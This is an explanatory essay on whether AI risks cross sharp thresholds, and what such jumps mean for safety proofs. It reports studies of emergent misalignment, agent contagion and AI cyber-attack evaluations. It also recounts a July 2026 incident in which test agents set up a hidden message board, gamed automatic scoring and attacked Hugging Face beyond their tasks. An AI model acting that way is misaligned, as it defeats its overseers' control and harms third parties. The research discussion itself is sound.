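For a threshold with a margin, the general bound is also much too pessimistic. The agent drives on without asking only if the mentor has driven on somewhere within the set distance. If that distance is no longer than the margin, the agent cannot reach the edge by copying, however many mistakes it makes. With a margin of 0.01, L is 100 and the bound for a million steps in one dimension is about 1, which would allow a large chance of disaster. The actual risk is zero, because the set distance is 0.0001, well below the margin. In ten dimensions the set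 distance is 0.27, so for the same guarantee the mentor would have to stay more than a quarter of the cube's width away from every fatal region.

Margins are probably the most practical answer to sharp thresholds, but they have two drawbacks. The mentor has to turn down some actions that would have been safe. The mentor also has to know roughly where the threshold is, because an estimate that may be off by 0.05 needs a margin larger than that. That is reasonable to expect for a cliff or a dose of medicine, but much harder for a kind of harm that has never happened.

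Margins do not solve the problem for the later proof, in which the agent also earns rewards. Plaut and colleagues require there that copying from a nearby state barely changes the probabilities of the next states. At 0.7 the cautious mentor switches from driving on to stopping. Both actions are safe there, but driving on moves the vehicle and stopping does not, so the next states differ completely. No finite L can cover this on a continuous line, though an L of 100 can if the possible positions are 0.01 apart. The stricter condition fits choices whose effects change gradually, such as how sharply to steer, better than a choice between going and stopping.

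### Learning the edge without a mentor

As AI systems multiply, giving each one a human supervisor may be impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) therefore studies an agent that has no mentor but can always stop safely. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions, and at each step it either follows that policy or does nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees a noisy measurement of the reward only when it acts.

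Here the reward for acting must itself be Lipschitz continuous. If it is 1 at a familiar point and L is 10, it cannot fall below 0 within a distance of 0.1, or below −1 within 0.2. The agent can move outwards in small steps and see the reward decline before the losses become disastrous. In the cliff example, the reward for driving on could be 1 at every position below 0.8. A measurement at 0.79 would then look the same as one at 0.1, so the agent would learn nothing about the edge until it went over.

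Even with smooth rewards, caution does not always keep regret small. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also consider a case in which every situation's distance from anything familiar equals the number of steps. With L = 1 and 1,000 steps, acting might earn 1 each time or lose 999 each time. The agent cannot find out which without trying, and if it never tries, it may give up 1,000 units of reward. No algorithm can guarantee a small average regret in this case.

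Their own algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar point, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. Its average regret shrinks to zero if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, although the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. Without a mentor who knows to stop early, the algorithm has to rely on smoothness for warning of harm.

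### Random variation

One reply is that real thresholds are rarely exact. A gust of wind or a patch of wet ground can change the last position from which a vehicle can safely drive on. If this position varies from step to step along a bell curve with standard deviation s, the risk of driving on rises along an S-shaped curve with a slope of at most about 0.4/s, instead of jumping.

How much this helps depends on s. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives an L of 4, which is small enough for the guarantee to be useful in one dimension. With a standard deviation of 0.001, L is 400, and the bound for a million steps is useless again.

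The tail of a bell curve never quite reaches zero, so driving on always carries some risk, and a mentor who always picked the safest action would never drive at all. A more useful mentor might stop four standard deviations before the average edge, where the risk of driving on is about 0.003%. Just past that point, copying "drive on" carries that risk however close the nearest example is, so strictly speaking, local generalization fails.

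This failure is mild. The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the largest loss from one mistake, so 100 mistakes with an extra loss of 0.003% each add only about 0.003 to the regret. The bound no longer goes to zero as the task gets longer, because the number of mistakes keeps growing, but that may be acceptable for a task of fixed length.

A similar idea appears in research on learning when mistakes are tolerable. According to *Learning-to-learn non-convex piecewise-Lipschitz functions* (2021), learning is impossible in general when losses can jump, but becomes possible if the jumps are not too concentrated, a condition called dispersion. *Semi-bandit Optimization in the Dispersed Setting* (2019) provides ways to prove that a sequence of losses meets this condition, for instance when the positions of the jumps are spread out on average.

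The regret bound in *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (2017) shows why this doesn't carry over to catastrophes. The bound allows the learner to suffer the full loss in every round whose jump lies close to the best choice. If there are a million rounds with one jump each, and the jumps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1,000 of them fall in any interval of length 0.001. Losing one unit in each of those rounds averages 0.001 per round, which is excellent if the losses are recoverable but unacceptable if each one is a catastrophe. Random variation helps against irreparable harm only if the agent also makes very few mistakes.

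### Not knowing where the edge is

Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can make the estimated risk rise gradually, as random variation would, but the threshold itself stays sharp. Suppose a bridge has a fixed breaking load that nobody knows, and every value between 10 and 20 tonnes seems equally likely. Each extra tonne in that range then adds ten percentage points to the estimated risk, though the bridge still has a sharp limit, say 14.2 tonnes.

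The theorem requires the actual chances of catastrophe to satisfy local generalization, and a smooth belief about those chances does not guarantee that they do. This matters most when the mentor knows more than the agent. An engineer who knows a bridge's limit might allow every load below 14.2 tonnes. If the agent sees the engineer allow 14.1 tonnes and therefore allows 14.25 tonnes, it destroys the bridge. Its mistakes cluster where the engineer's answer changes, which is also where they are fatal, so averaging over all the places where the limit might have been makes the agent look safer than it is.

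Better information also makes the belief steeper. If an inspection narrows the limit to between 14 and 14.5 tonnes, the slope inside that range is two per tonne, twenty times what it was. An L based on ignorance therefore goes out of date as people learn. Inspections are still worth doing, since they also show that loads below 14 tonnes are safe. A smooth belief can still be a sensible basis for deciding how large a step to risk, but the theorem solves a different problem.

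### Choosing a better description

Plaut and colleagues address abrupt changes in risk. If the risk of cancer rose suddenly for spots above 3 mm, they argue, a good description of the spots would not treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as similar. Local generalization could then hold under that description, even though it fails when spots are compared only by their size in millimeters.

Such a description always exists. If any two different situations are defined to be a distance of 1 apart, L = 1 covers every possible harm, but every new situation is then unfamiliar and the agent has to ask each time. Stretching the whole scale lowers L, but it also gives the agent a correspondingly longer range to cover with questions.

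Stretching only the dangerous part adds far less length than stretching the whole scale. If risk rises from 0 to 1 between 0.500 and 0.501, a new scale could expand that interval to a length of 1 and leave the rest alone. L would fall from 1,000 to 1, while the total length would only double. If risk truly jumps, the new scale would insert a gap between the two sides of the jump. But whoever makes the scale has to know where the threshold is, and that is often what the agent was supposed to learn safely.

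The agent's measure of distance also has to agree with the description that makes risk smooth, or the description is of no use. An agent with the wrong measure will judge a fatal situation familiar and act without asking. Its safety check will appear to work normally, because the check only compares distances.

Nor can any measure separate situations by something the agent cannot observe, and Plaut and colleagues list full observability among their limiting assumptions.

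### Delayed and collective harm

Local generalization can hold at every step even though the catastrophe model does not count the harm at all. The model compares the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent actually meets. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant skips maintenance on a tank, and nothing done afterwards can stop the tank from bursting 100 steps later. At the step when it bursts, the mentor would have done no better, so the agent has no regret for that step.

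One remedy is to count an action as catastrophic if it makes a later disaster unavoidable. The delay before the disaster does not disrupt the agent's learning, because the agent never observes its payoffs. But local generalization then has to hold for the eventual outcome, and small differences can grow large by then, as the gap between the two chairs did.

The later proof deals with delay more directly, since the mentor starts separately from the same state and never skips the maintenance. But it requires a stricter form of local generalization, and the state has to include the tank's condition. If corrosion builds up where no sensor can detect it, two states may look identical to the agent but lead to different outcomes.

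Harm that depends on the combined actions of many agents is harder to fit into the proof. Suppose 1,000 agents each decide whether to draw power from the same grid, and there is a 50% chance of permanent damage if more than 500 do so at once. 600 of them draw power, although all of their mentors would have refrained. If any one of these agents had followed its mentor, 599 would still have drawn power and the risk would still have been 50%. Each agent therefore has zero regret, even though together they created a 50% chance of permanent damage that their mentors would have avoided.

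Even without a shared threshold, small risks add up across many agents as they do over many steps. A guarantee for the whole group would have to treat it as a single agent, with a description of the situation that covers everything its members do. Each dimension added to that description weakens the bounds. A single number for the total load on the grid might be enough, if someone measures it and every agent can see it before acting.

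## Sudden changes in the abilities and conduct of AI models

AI models keep changing, whereas a cliff stays in place while an agent learns about it. People who trust a new model because an earlier one behaved well are reasoning from a known case to a nearby one, as the agent does. That reasoning fails if a small change to a model can greatly alter its abilities or behavior.

What counts as a small change depends on whether developers train a model for more steps, build a larger one, alter the mix of training data or release a successor.

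### Emergent abilities

The dispute over abrupt gains in ability was first about the scale of models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than guessing up to a certain scale and clearly better beyond it. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, and Google's LaMDA needed about five times as many.

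Flat results at small scale misled even the models' developers. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general type, simply by making it larger.

The graphs can't show how sudden these gains were, because each point is a separate model and the points are far apart. The two PaLM models on either side of the rise differ about tenfold in training computation. The ability could have jumped somewhere in that range or grown steadily across it. Wei and colleagues also note that better training data may lower the threshold for an ability.

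### Fifty steps in a row

Wei and colleagues warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued more generally that emergent abilities may be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found sharp jumps when they scored models by exact matches, but the same models improved along a smooth, predictable curve when they scored them by the probability they gave to each correct piece of text.

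A model's ability to complete a task can change suddenly when the task requires a chain of successful steps. If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing it is p to the power of 50.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.001% |
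| 90% | 9 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 18 | 8% |
| 99% | 39 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49 | 95% |

As the reliability of each step, p, rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing the whole 50-step task rises more than a hundredfold. This is still not a true jump. The slope of the curve is 50 × p^49, which never exceeds 50, so the chance of success is Lipschitz continuous in p with L = 50. But the curve is steep enough to matter, because raising p from 99% to 100% adds almost 40 percentage points to the chance of success. For a task of 500 steps, L is 500.

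A single new behavior can move a model across much of this range. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, then starts to detect failures and retry once. If a failed attempt does no damage and the retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, only 1% of steps still fail. That raises p from 0.90 to 0.99, and the chance of completing the whole task from 0.5% to 61%.

A jump in a model's score that comes from how ability is measured can still reflect a real jump in harm. If an attack on a computer network needs all 50 steps, an attacker who completes 18 of them doesn't do 36% of the damage, so the harm follows the all-or-nothing score. But each abusive message does some harm by itself, so a smoother score better describes the total harm from such messages.

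The smooth score is also more useful for forecasting. In the table, average progress doubles from 9 steps to 18 while completion is still rare. But we can see progress without knowing when it will matter. Wei and colleagues found that on six tasks, small models were already giving more probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed near chance, but the researchers could not use this to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise.

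### Thresholds that remain

Multiple-choice questions are also scored all-or-nothing, but they have no chain of steps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at intermediate stages of training on two large sets of such questions. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. All three measures improved markedly only once the pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. They concluded that continuous measures cannot remove this "tipping point".

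Their finding could be explained by a curve that is flat and then starts to climb, without a jump or a tipping point in the sense of a shift that is hard to undo. Such a curve has a corner, but its L can be modest. The climb is still hard to forecast, because measurements on the flat part contain no sign of it. A risk could therefore be smooth enough for a safety proof and still arrive without warning.

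*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) counters the mirage argument with a firmer threshold. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve a certain retrieval problem, and that minimum depends on the problem's difficulty. Layers come in whole numbers, so this threshold doesn't depend on how the answers are scored. But everyday tasks probably mix problems of many difficulties, and their thresholds could average out into a gradual change, like those of separate patches of permafrost.

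Abilities can also drop suddenly when a model is compressed. Developers often store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance can collapse once precision falls below a certain point, though larger models tolerate lower precision.

The best-known abrupt change during training is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. Small networks learned the modular arithmetic examples they were trained on but failed on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly got the new ones right too. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel later modelled this as a first-order phase transition, in which one state becomes less stable than a competing one.

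Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for something similar in ordinary text. They trained a tiny model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and found an abrupt change in its vocabulary early in training that the loss curve did not show. This is weak evidence because the model has only 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and because a word is correct only if every letter is, so the calculation for chains of steps may explain part of the change.

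Recent work mostly avoids claiming either that all emergence is a mirage or that none of it is. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) rejects both views and argues that the answer depends partly on the task and on how the model learns. Part of the dispute is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. A safety argument doesn't need to settle the definition, because it depends on how steeply a particular harm rises with the factor that developers are changing.

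### Bad conduct that spreads

A model's conduct can also change in ways that its training data would not suggest. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that a language model trained to write insecure code could also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Training on matched control data did not have this effect. Emergent misalignment arises in fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

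In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues looked for the moment when models change. They produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters by fine-tuning them on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. In their simplest set-up, they froze the model's weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that shifts the model's internal activity along a single direction. Within a short stretch of training, this direction turned sharply and the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the examples push on the weights, peaked. They linked this internal transition to an abrupt change in conduct.

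Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured the change in conduct more closely. They compared the full range of a model's answers at successive points in fine-tuning. They also had another language model rate the answers on qualities described in plain language, such as alignment and verbosity, and used the ratings to measure how much of the overall change each quality accounted for. The change in conduct came later than the peak in the gradient norm alone would suggest. If that order were reliable, the peak might give early warning of the change.

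In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but found no internal transition that consistently predicted its onset. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 6,000 pairs of risky and safe answers to financial questions. In one series they trained it on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and in the other they started with safe answers, switched to risky ones, and then returned to safe ones.

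At regular intervals, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each. A second model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The share of misaligned answers rose sharply once the risky training began, but the internal signals did not track this rise. The adapter's direction turned suddenly around step 200 of the first phase, with no corresponding change in the model's behavior. In later phases, the direction swung back and forth whether the training data were risky or safe.

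The experiment's apparent hysteresis, a seemingly lasting change in the model's state, was largely a side effect of answer length. At first, about 40 safe examples removed most of the bad conduct, and a second round of risky training did not bring it back. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky training could misalign the model again.

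This weakens the case for a tipping point during training, but it suggests a different problem when the training data changes. Two training sets can contain equally sound advice and still affect conduct differently because one is wordier. A developer who describes the data only by its content will consider the two sets almost identical. That description omits the difference in wordiness, just as the earlier one omitted whether Gupta's folder existed.

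The study does not show that conduct changes smoothly either. It covers one base model, and its cut-off score can exaggerate a change. If typical alignment ratings fell from 35 to 25, the share of answers below 30 would rise sharply. Rao and colleagues themselves say that alignment lacks a smooth, calibrated measure.

Even if such a change really were abrupt, the developer could reverse it by restoring the earlier version of the model, provided they had kept it. Any irreparable harm would come from what the changed model did before then.

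### From never to always

Successive model releases can differ far more than neighbouring training steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

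The scores do not transfer directly to real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The underlying improvement may have been less abrupt than the change in scores. Eleven successes in 11 runs would be unlikely if GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were below about 76%. In a task of 50 equally hard steps, a 76% success rate requires about 99.5% reliability at each step. A model with 94% reliability at each step would complete the same task less than once in 20 runs. With only a few attempts by each model, this difference in reliability could easily look like a change from never succeeding to always succeeding.

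Progress had been visible on an earlier, easier network that required 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same limit on how much text each model could process, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 to 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. A score that counted only complete attacks would have stayed at zero for those 18 months.

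If all 32 steps were equally hard and every run ended at its first failure, an average of 9.8 completed steps would imply about 91% reliability per step and a 5% chance of completing the attack. This crude model suggests that complete attacks were close. In April 2026 the institute reported the first complete attack, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A later version of the same model completed the attack in six of ten attempts, so large gains can also occur between versions that share a name.

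Cheaper tests showed that models' hacking abilities were improving but underestimated how quickly. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of self-contained hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models did substantially better than either trend.

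Those tests were also becoming too easy to show how much better the next model would be. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and without a cap on the amount of text, success rates were too high for the institute to calculate a task length. Zero Energy now has the same problem. Both Astra models score 100%, although Constantin reports that the median time to a solution fell from 42.6 hours with the first to 15.4 hours with the second.

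Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found a large rise, but nothing like a change from never to always. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long, multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
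| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The pattern partly resembles a chain of steps, because the gains were modest on two kinds of short task but performance doubled on long ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group on real systems. One model can therefore seem much better than the other, somewhat better or no better, depending on how hard the test is.

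There was some warning before the release. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, and Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the top rating, "Critical". But this warning came from testing the new model after it already had the ability. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." People who followed the partial scores had good reason to expect a success eventually, but much less reason to expect it from this release.

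### One leap or many small steps

A broader dispute is whether AI ability as a whole will rise suddenly. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares described a "sharp left turn". *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews this idea and the replies to it. Soares expects that at some point one team's AI will generalise so well that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. He expects that its alignment, meaning how well its aims match those its developers intended, will at the same time prove to have been shallow.

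Soares argues by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but it produced hunger and sexual desire rather than a conscious aim of spreading genes. These drives led to many descendants until people understood enough to invent contraception. Human abilities carried over to the new conditions, but human behaviour no longer matched what evolution had selected for.

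To explain the leap in ability, Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Humans used this combination to create science from scratch, and chimpanzees lack it. An AI that acquired the missing parts could go from repeating existing knowledge to extending it without limit. In early 2025, Byrnes judged that public models did not have the full combination to any significant degree.

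Quintin Pope, another researcher, thinks the analogy with evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI abilities. Pope argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more knowledge. Language models already absorb human knowledge on that scale, so in Pope's view they have taken the step that made human progress look sudden. Byrnes replies that Pope considers only how ideas are generated and passed on, and leaves out the ability to judge which ideas make sense and to keep building on them.

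AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He expected that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, many people will have built and used slightly worse ones, which will already have changed it a great deal. He made a testable prediction that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any growth in history.

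Christiano also answers the comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, so large gains were available once those skills became useful. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities and should make such gains as they become available. This argument is persuasive for abilities that people want and can measure, but less so for an ability that is of little use until several parts work together, as with the model that learns to check its steps and try again.

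The evidence on current models does not settle the matter. Emergent misalignment follows from training on bad examples, so it does not support Soares's prediction that good conduct will fail because ability has grown. The cyber results fit Christiano's view in that weaker models had made partial progress for two years, but a single release still raised the success rate on Zero Energy from zero to 100%.

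Christiano's test concerns the whole economy, which averages the effects of thousands of abilities that improve at different times. The economy can therefore grow smoothly even if single abilities change abruptly, and one such change may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

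## Thresholds in how AI harms build up and spread

A model that improves smoothly can still cause abrupt harm if the world around it has a threshold. Such a threshold may arise as other AI systems copy the model's behavior, people come to depend on it, or institutions weaken. It matters for the safety proofs whether risk jumps at the threshold or only starts to rise faster, but the people affected are also concerned with whether the harm can be undone.

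### Contagion among agents

Suppose an AI agent starts cheating on its tasks and other agents pick up the habit from it. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that pick up the habit from one cheating agent while nearly all the others are still honest. If R is below 1, each wave of new cheaters is smaller than the last, and the cheating dies out. If R is above 1, the cheating can spread until too few honest agents are left to keep it growing.

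In the simplest model from epidemiology, agents mix at random and each catches the habit at most once. The share z that a large outbreak finally reaches then solves

z = 1 − exp(−R × z)

Here exp(−R × z) is the share of agents that escape. The solution z is still 0 at R = 1, then rises to about 2% at R = 1.01, 18% at 1.1 and 58% at 1.5. The curve has a corner at R = 1 but no jump, and its slope never exceeds 2, so it is Lipschitz continuous with L = 2. It also has no hysteresis, because an outbreak shrinks again once people bring R below 1.

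The corner can turn into a jump if the harm has a threshold of its own. Suppose a power grid suffers permanent damage once 10% of a very large population of agents have joined an attack on it. Outbreaks reach that size when R is about 1.054. If many agents start the habit independently, the risk to the grid is close to 0 just below that value and close to 1 just above it. If only one agent starts it, most outbreaks die out by chance, so the risk at that value jumps from 0 to only about 10%.

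*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. For a group of identical agents, R is the number of others that receive a harmful plan from one affected agent, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts it. R is lower if an affected agent corrects itself, or if people isolate or reset it, because the agent then has less time to spread the plan.

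Wu and colleagues measured something close to the chance of adoption by testing agents on 20 simulated workplace tasks. On normal versions of the tasks, each model carried out a prohibited action at most once. When told to continue unfinished work in which a predecessor was about to take the prohibited action, the agents took it in 40% to 95% of tasks, depending on the model. If these were the real chances of adoption, R would pass 1 once each affected agent reached, on average, more than 2.5 others at the 40% rate, or just over one at the 95% rate. However, a model with weakened safeguards wrote the unfinished work, and the researchers did not measure how often agents pass such plans on, so R is unknown.

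### When one contact is not enough

Contagion can produce a true jump if agents wait for several others to act before they join in. Suppose that in a very large population, each agent watches ten others chosen at random and joins once two of them have joined. If 0.5% of the agents start, fewer than 1% end up joining, but if 0.7% start, everyone does. Below the threshold between these two values, the spread stops because few agents ever see two others join, while above it each round of newcomers eventually brings in a larger one.

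This kind of contagion can also have hysteresis. If the original 0.7% later withdraw, the remaining agents still see nearly all their contacts taking part and have no reason to leave.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found both smooth growth and sudden jumps in how far posts spread in simulations of 1,000 agents built on a small language model. Each agent learned how many of its contacts had shared a political post and decided whether to share it too. When agents averaged two contacts, the reach of three of the four posts grew smoothly with the number of agents that started them. The fourth, about gun rights, jumped to 73% of the population once about 1.6% of agents had started it. When agents averaged five contacts, the reach of all four posts jumped, and the percentage of agents that had to start a post before it jumped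 ranged from about 6% to 21%.

Single agents usually responded gradually, becoming more likely to share as more of their contacts did. The jumps came from how the agents were connected, so a developer who sees a smooth response in one agent can't infer that a thousand connected agents will respond smoothly. With only 1,000 agents, random variation turns the jump into a very steep slope.

Tests on single agents can still predict such a jump if they cover the right conditions. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers, then used the answers to calculate where the cascades should tip. The calculation closely matched most of the simulations. When they averaged the answers over the number of contacts, the calculation missed the gun-rights cascade on the sparse network altogether. The simulated agents could not take back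 a post, so the study gives no evidence about hysteresis.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the attack spread. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt was a METR contractor.

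OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on July 8 one of them set up a message board on a system they shared. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours, and roughly 1,200 had used it by July 13. At first they mostly worked together on valid solutions to their tasks, but by July 10 most of their messages were about ways to trick the test's automatic scoring. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers and another confirmed it. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part in all. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined quickly, even though they described it in their recorded reasoning as outside their tasks.

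These numbers are not enough to estimate R. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Only a few percent of them were on the board, and the attack reached almost all of those. Many agents came across the board while looking for ways to cheat at impossible tasks, and OpenAI launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11, so some of the growth would have happened even if no agent had influenced another.

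The sudden switch to the attack is also ambiguous. Everyone on the board could read the same messages, so hundreds of agents may have responded separately to one useful discovery. It would look much the same from outside if agents had instead followed each other once the number of participants passed a threshold.

Activity fell sharply on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended. That stopped the spread, but any information the intruders had already seen remained compromised.

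### A crash that reversed

The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 shows that abrupt harm among connected systems can be short-lived. Automated trading helped drive US share prices down by several percent within minutes. A built-in safeguard then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and the market regained most of its losses within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

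Some traders still lost money, but the market could recover because the companies were worth about as much as before, which gave buyers a reason to return, and because the exchanges had records they could use to cancel trades. Neither kind of recovery is possible after secrets leak.

### Loss of human skill

People who rely on AI may lose the ability to do without it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that this loss has a critical threshold and is practically irreversible. Their model tracks people's skill, H, and the share of tasks they delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

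dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do themselves, at a speed set by α, and forget in proportion to what they delegate, at a speed set by β. Learning is slow for people with very little skill, but the small number ε keeps it from stopping entirely. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill and when other people delegate. The strength of the first effect is γ, and the strength of the second, which represents social pressure, is δ.

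The two equations form a reinforcing feedback. Delegation lowers skill, and lower skill makes the AI look better by comparison, so people delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. When K was below 0.80, average skill at the end stayed above 0.8. Average skill fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where skill drops most steeply as K increases.

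The steepest slope is 12, so skill falls by about 0.12 when K rises by 0.01. The change is steep, but the smoothness assumption holds with L = 12. However, the average may hide sharper changes in individuals, as it does for patches of permafrost. An average skill of 0.59 could mean that everyone has lost some ability or that some people have lost nearly all of theirs.

The equations have a true threshold at K = 1. Without random variation, full skill with no delegation is stable at every K below 1, and complete dependence is stable at every K, so where people end up depends on where they start. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse near K = 0.85 in their simulation to random variation, which pushes people from one state towards the other. But this lower threshold may largely reflect the simulation's starting point. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and already delegate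 a tenth of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step.

The paper also overestimates how long lost skill takes to recover, which weakens its case for irreversibility. It estimates that if people gave up AI completely, their skill would need about 2,000 time steps to climb from 0 to 0.5. Solving the first equation with the same values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, gives only about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Another test in the paper found recovery times of 78 steps or less. The model does have hysteresis as long as people remain free to delegate, since making the AI somewhat worse does not restore the skill of people who already depend on it completely. At a K of 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of all tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31.

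The data behind the model provide little evidence about a threshold. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate for each of four occupations or activities from a single measured decline, so the model was almost certain to fit. These declines included a 17% drop in students' exam scores after four sessions with GPT-4 and a 21% drop in how often endoscopists detected precancerous growths after 12 weeks with AI assistance. A larger analysis fits 102 mathematics results from 15 countries with only three parameters. But it uses each country's internet adoption as the rate of delegation, so it tests only the first equation, and the threshold depends on both. Park and colleagues write that the evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the threshold.

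According to the paper's table, AI has already passed the threshold. GPT-4's average score relative to human experts on four tests was 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1's was 0.96 in April 2025. The lack of an obvious collapse since then is only partial evidence against the model, because some skills fade slowly. At the rate fitted to airline pilots, skill halves after about 29 years of complete delegation. At the rate fitted to endoscopists, it halves after about 35 weeks, so doctors who have used AI tools for several years would provide a much quicker test.

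### Small harms that add up

Lost skills could be one of many harms that together weaken a society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the "decisive" route, an extremely powerful AI causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. On the "accumulative" route, smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse.

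Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with an imagined world in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The harms also make each other worse. When citizens resist surveillance, for example, governments respond with more of it, which weakens democracy further.

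In the chair analogy, the floor tilts slowly until an ordinary bump can knock the chair over. The probability of collapse can change gradually even though the collapse itself is sudden. Suppose the worst shock in any year follows a bell curve, and resilience is the largest shock a society can survive, measured in standard deviations above the average.

| Resilience | Chance of collapse in a year |
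|---|---|
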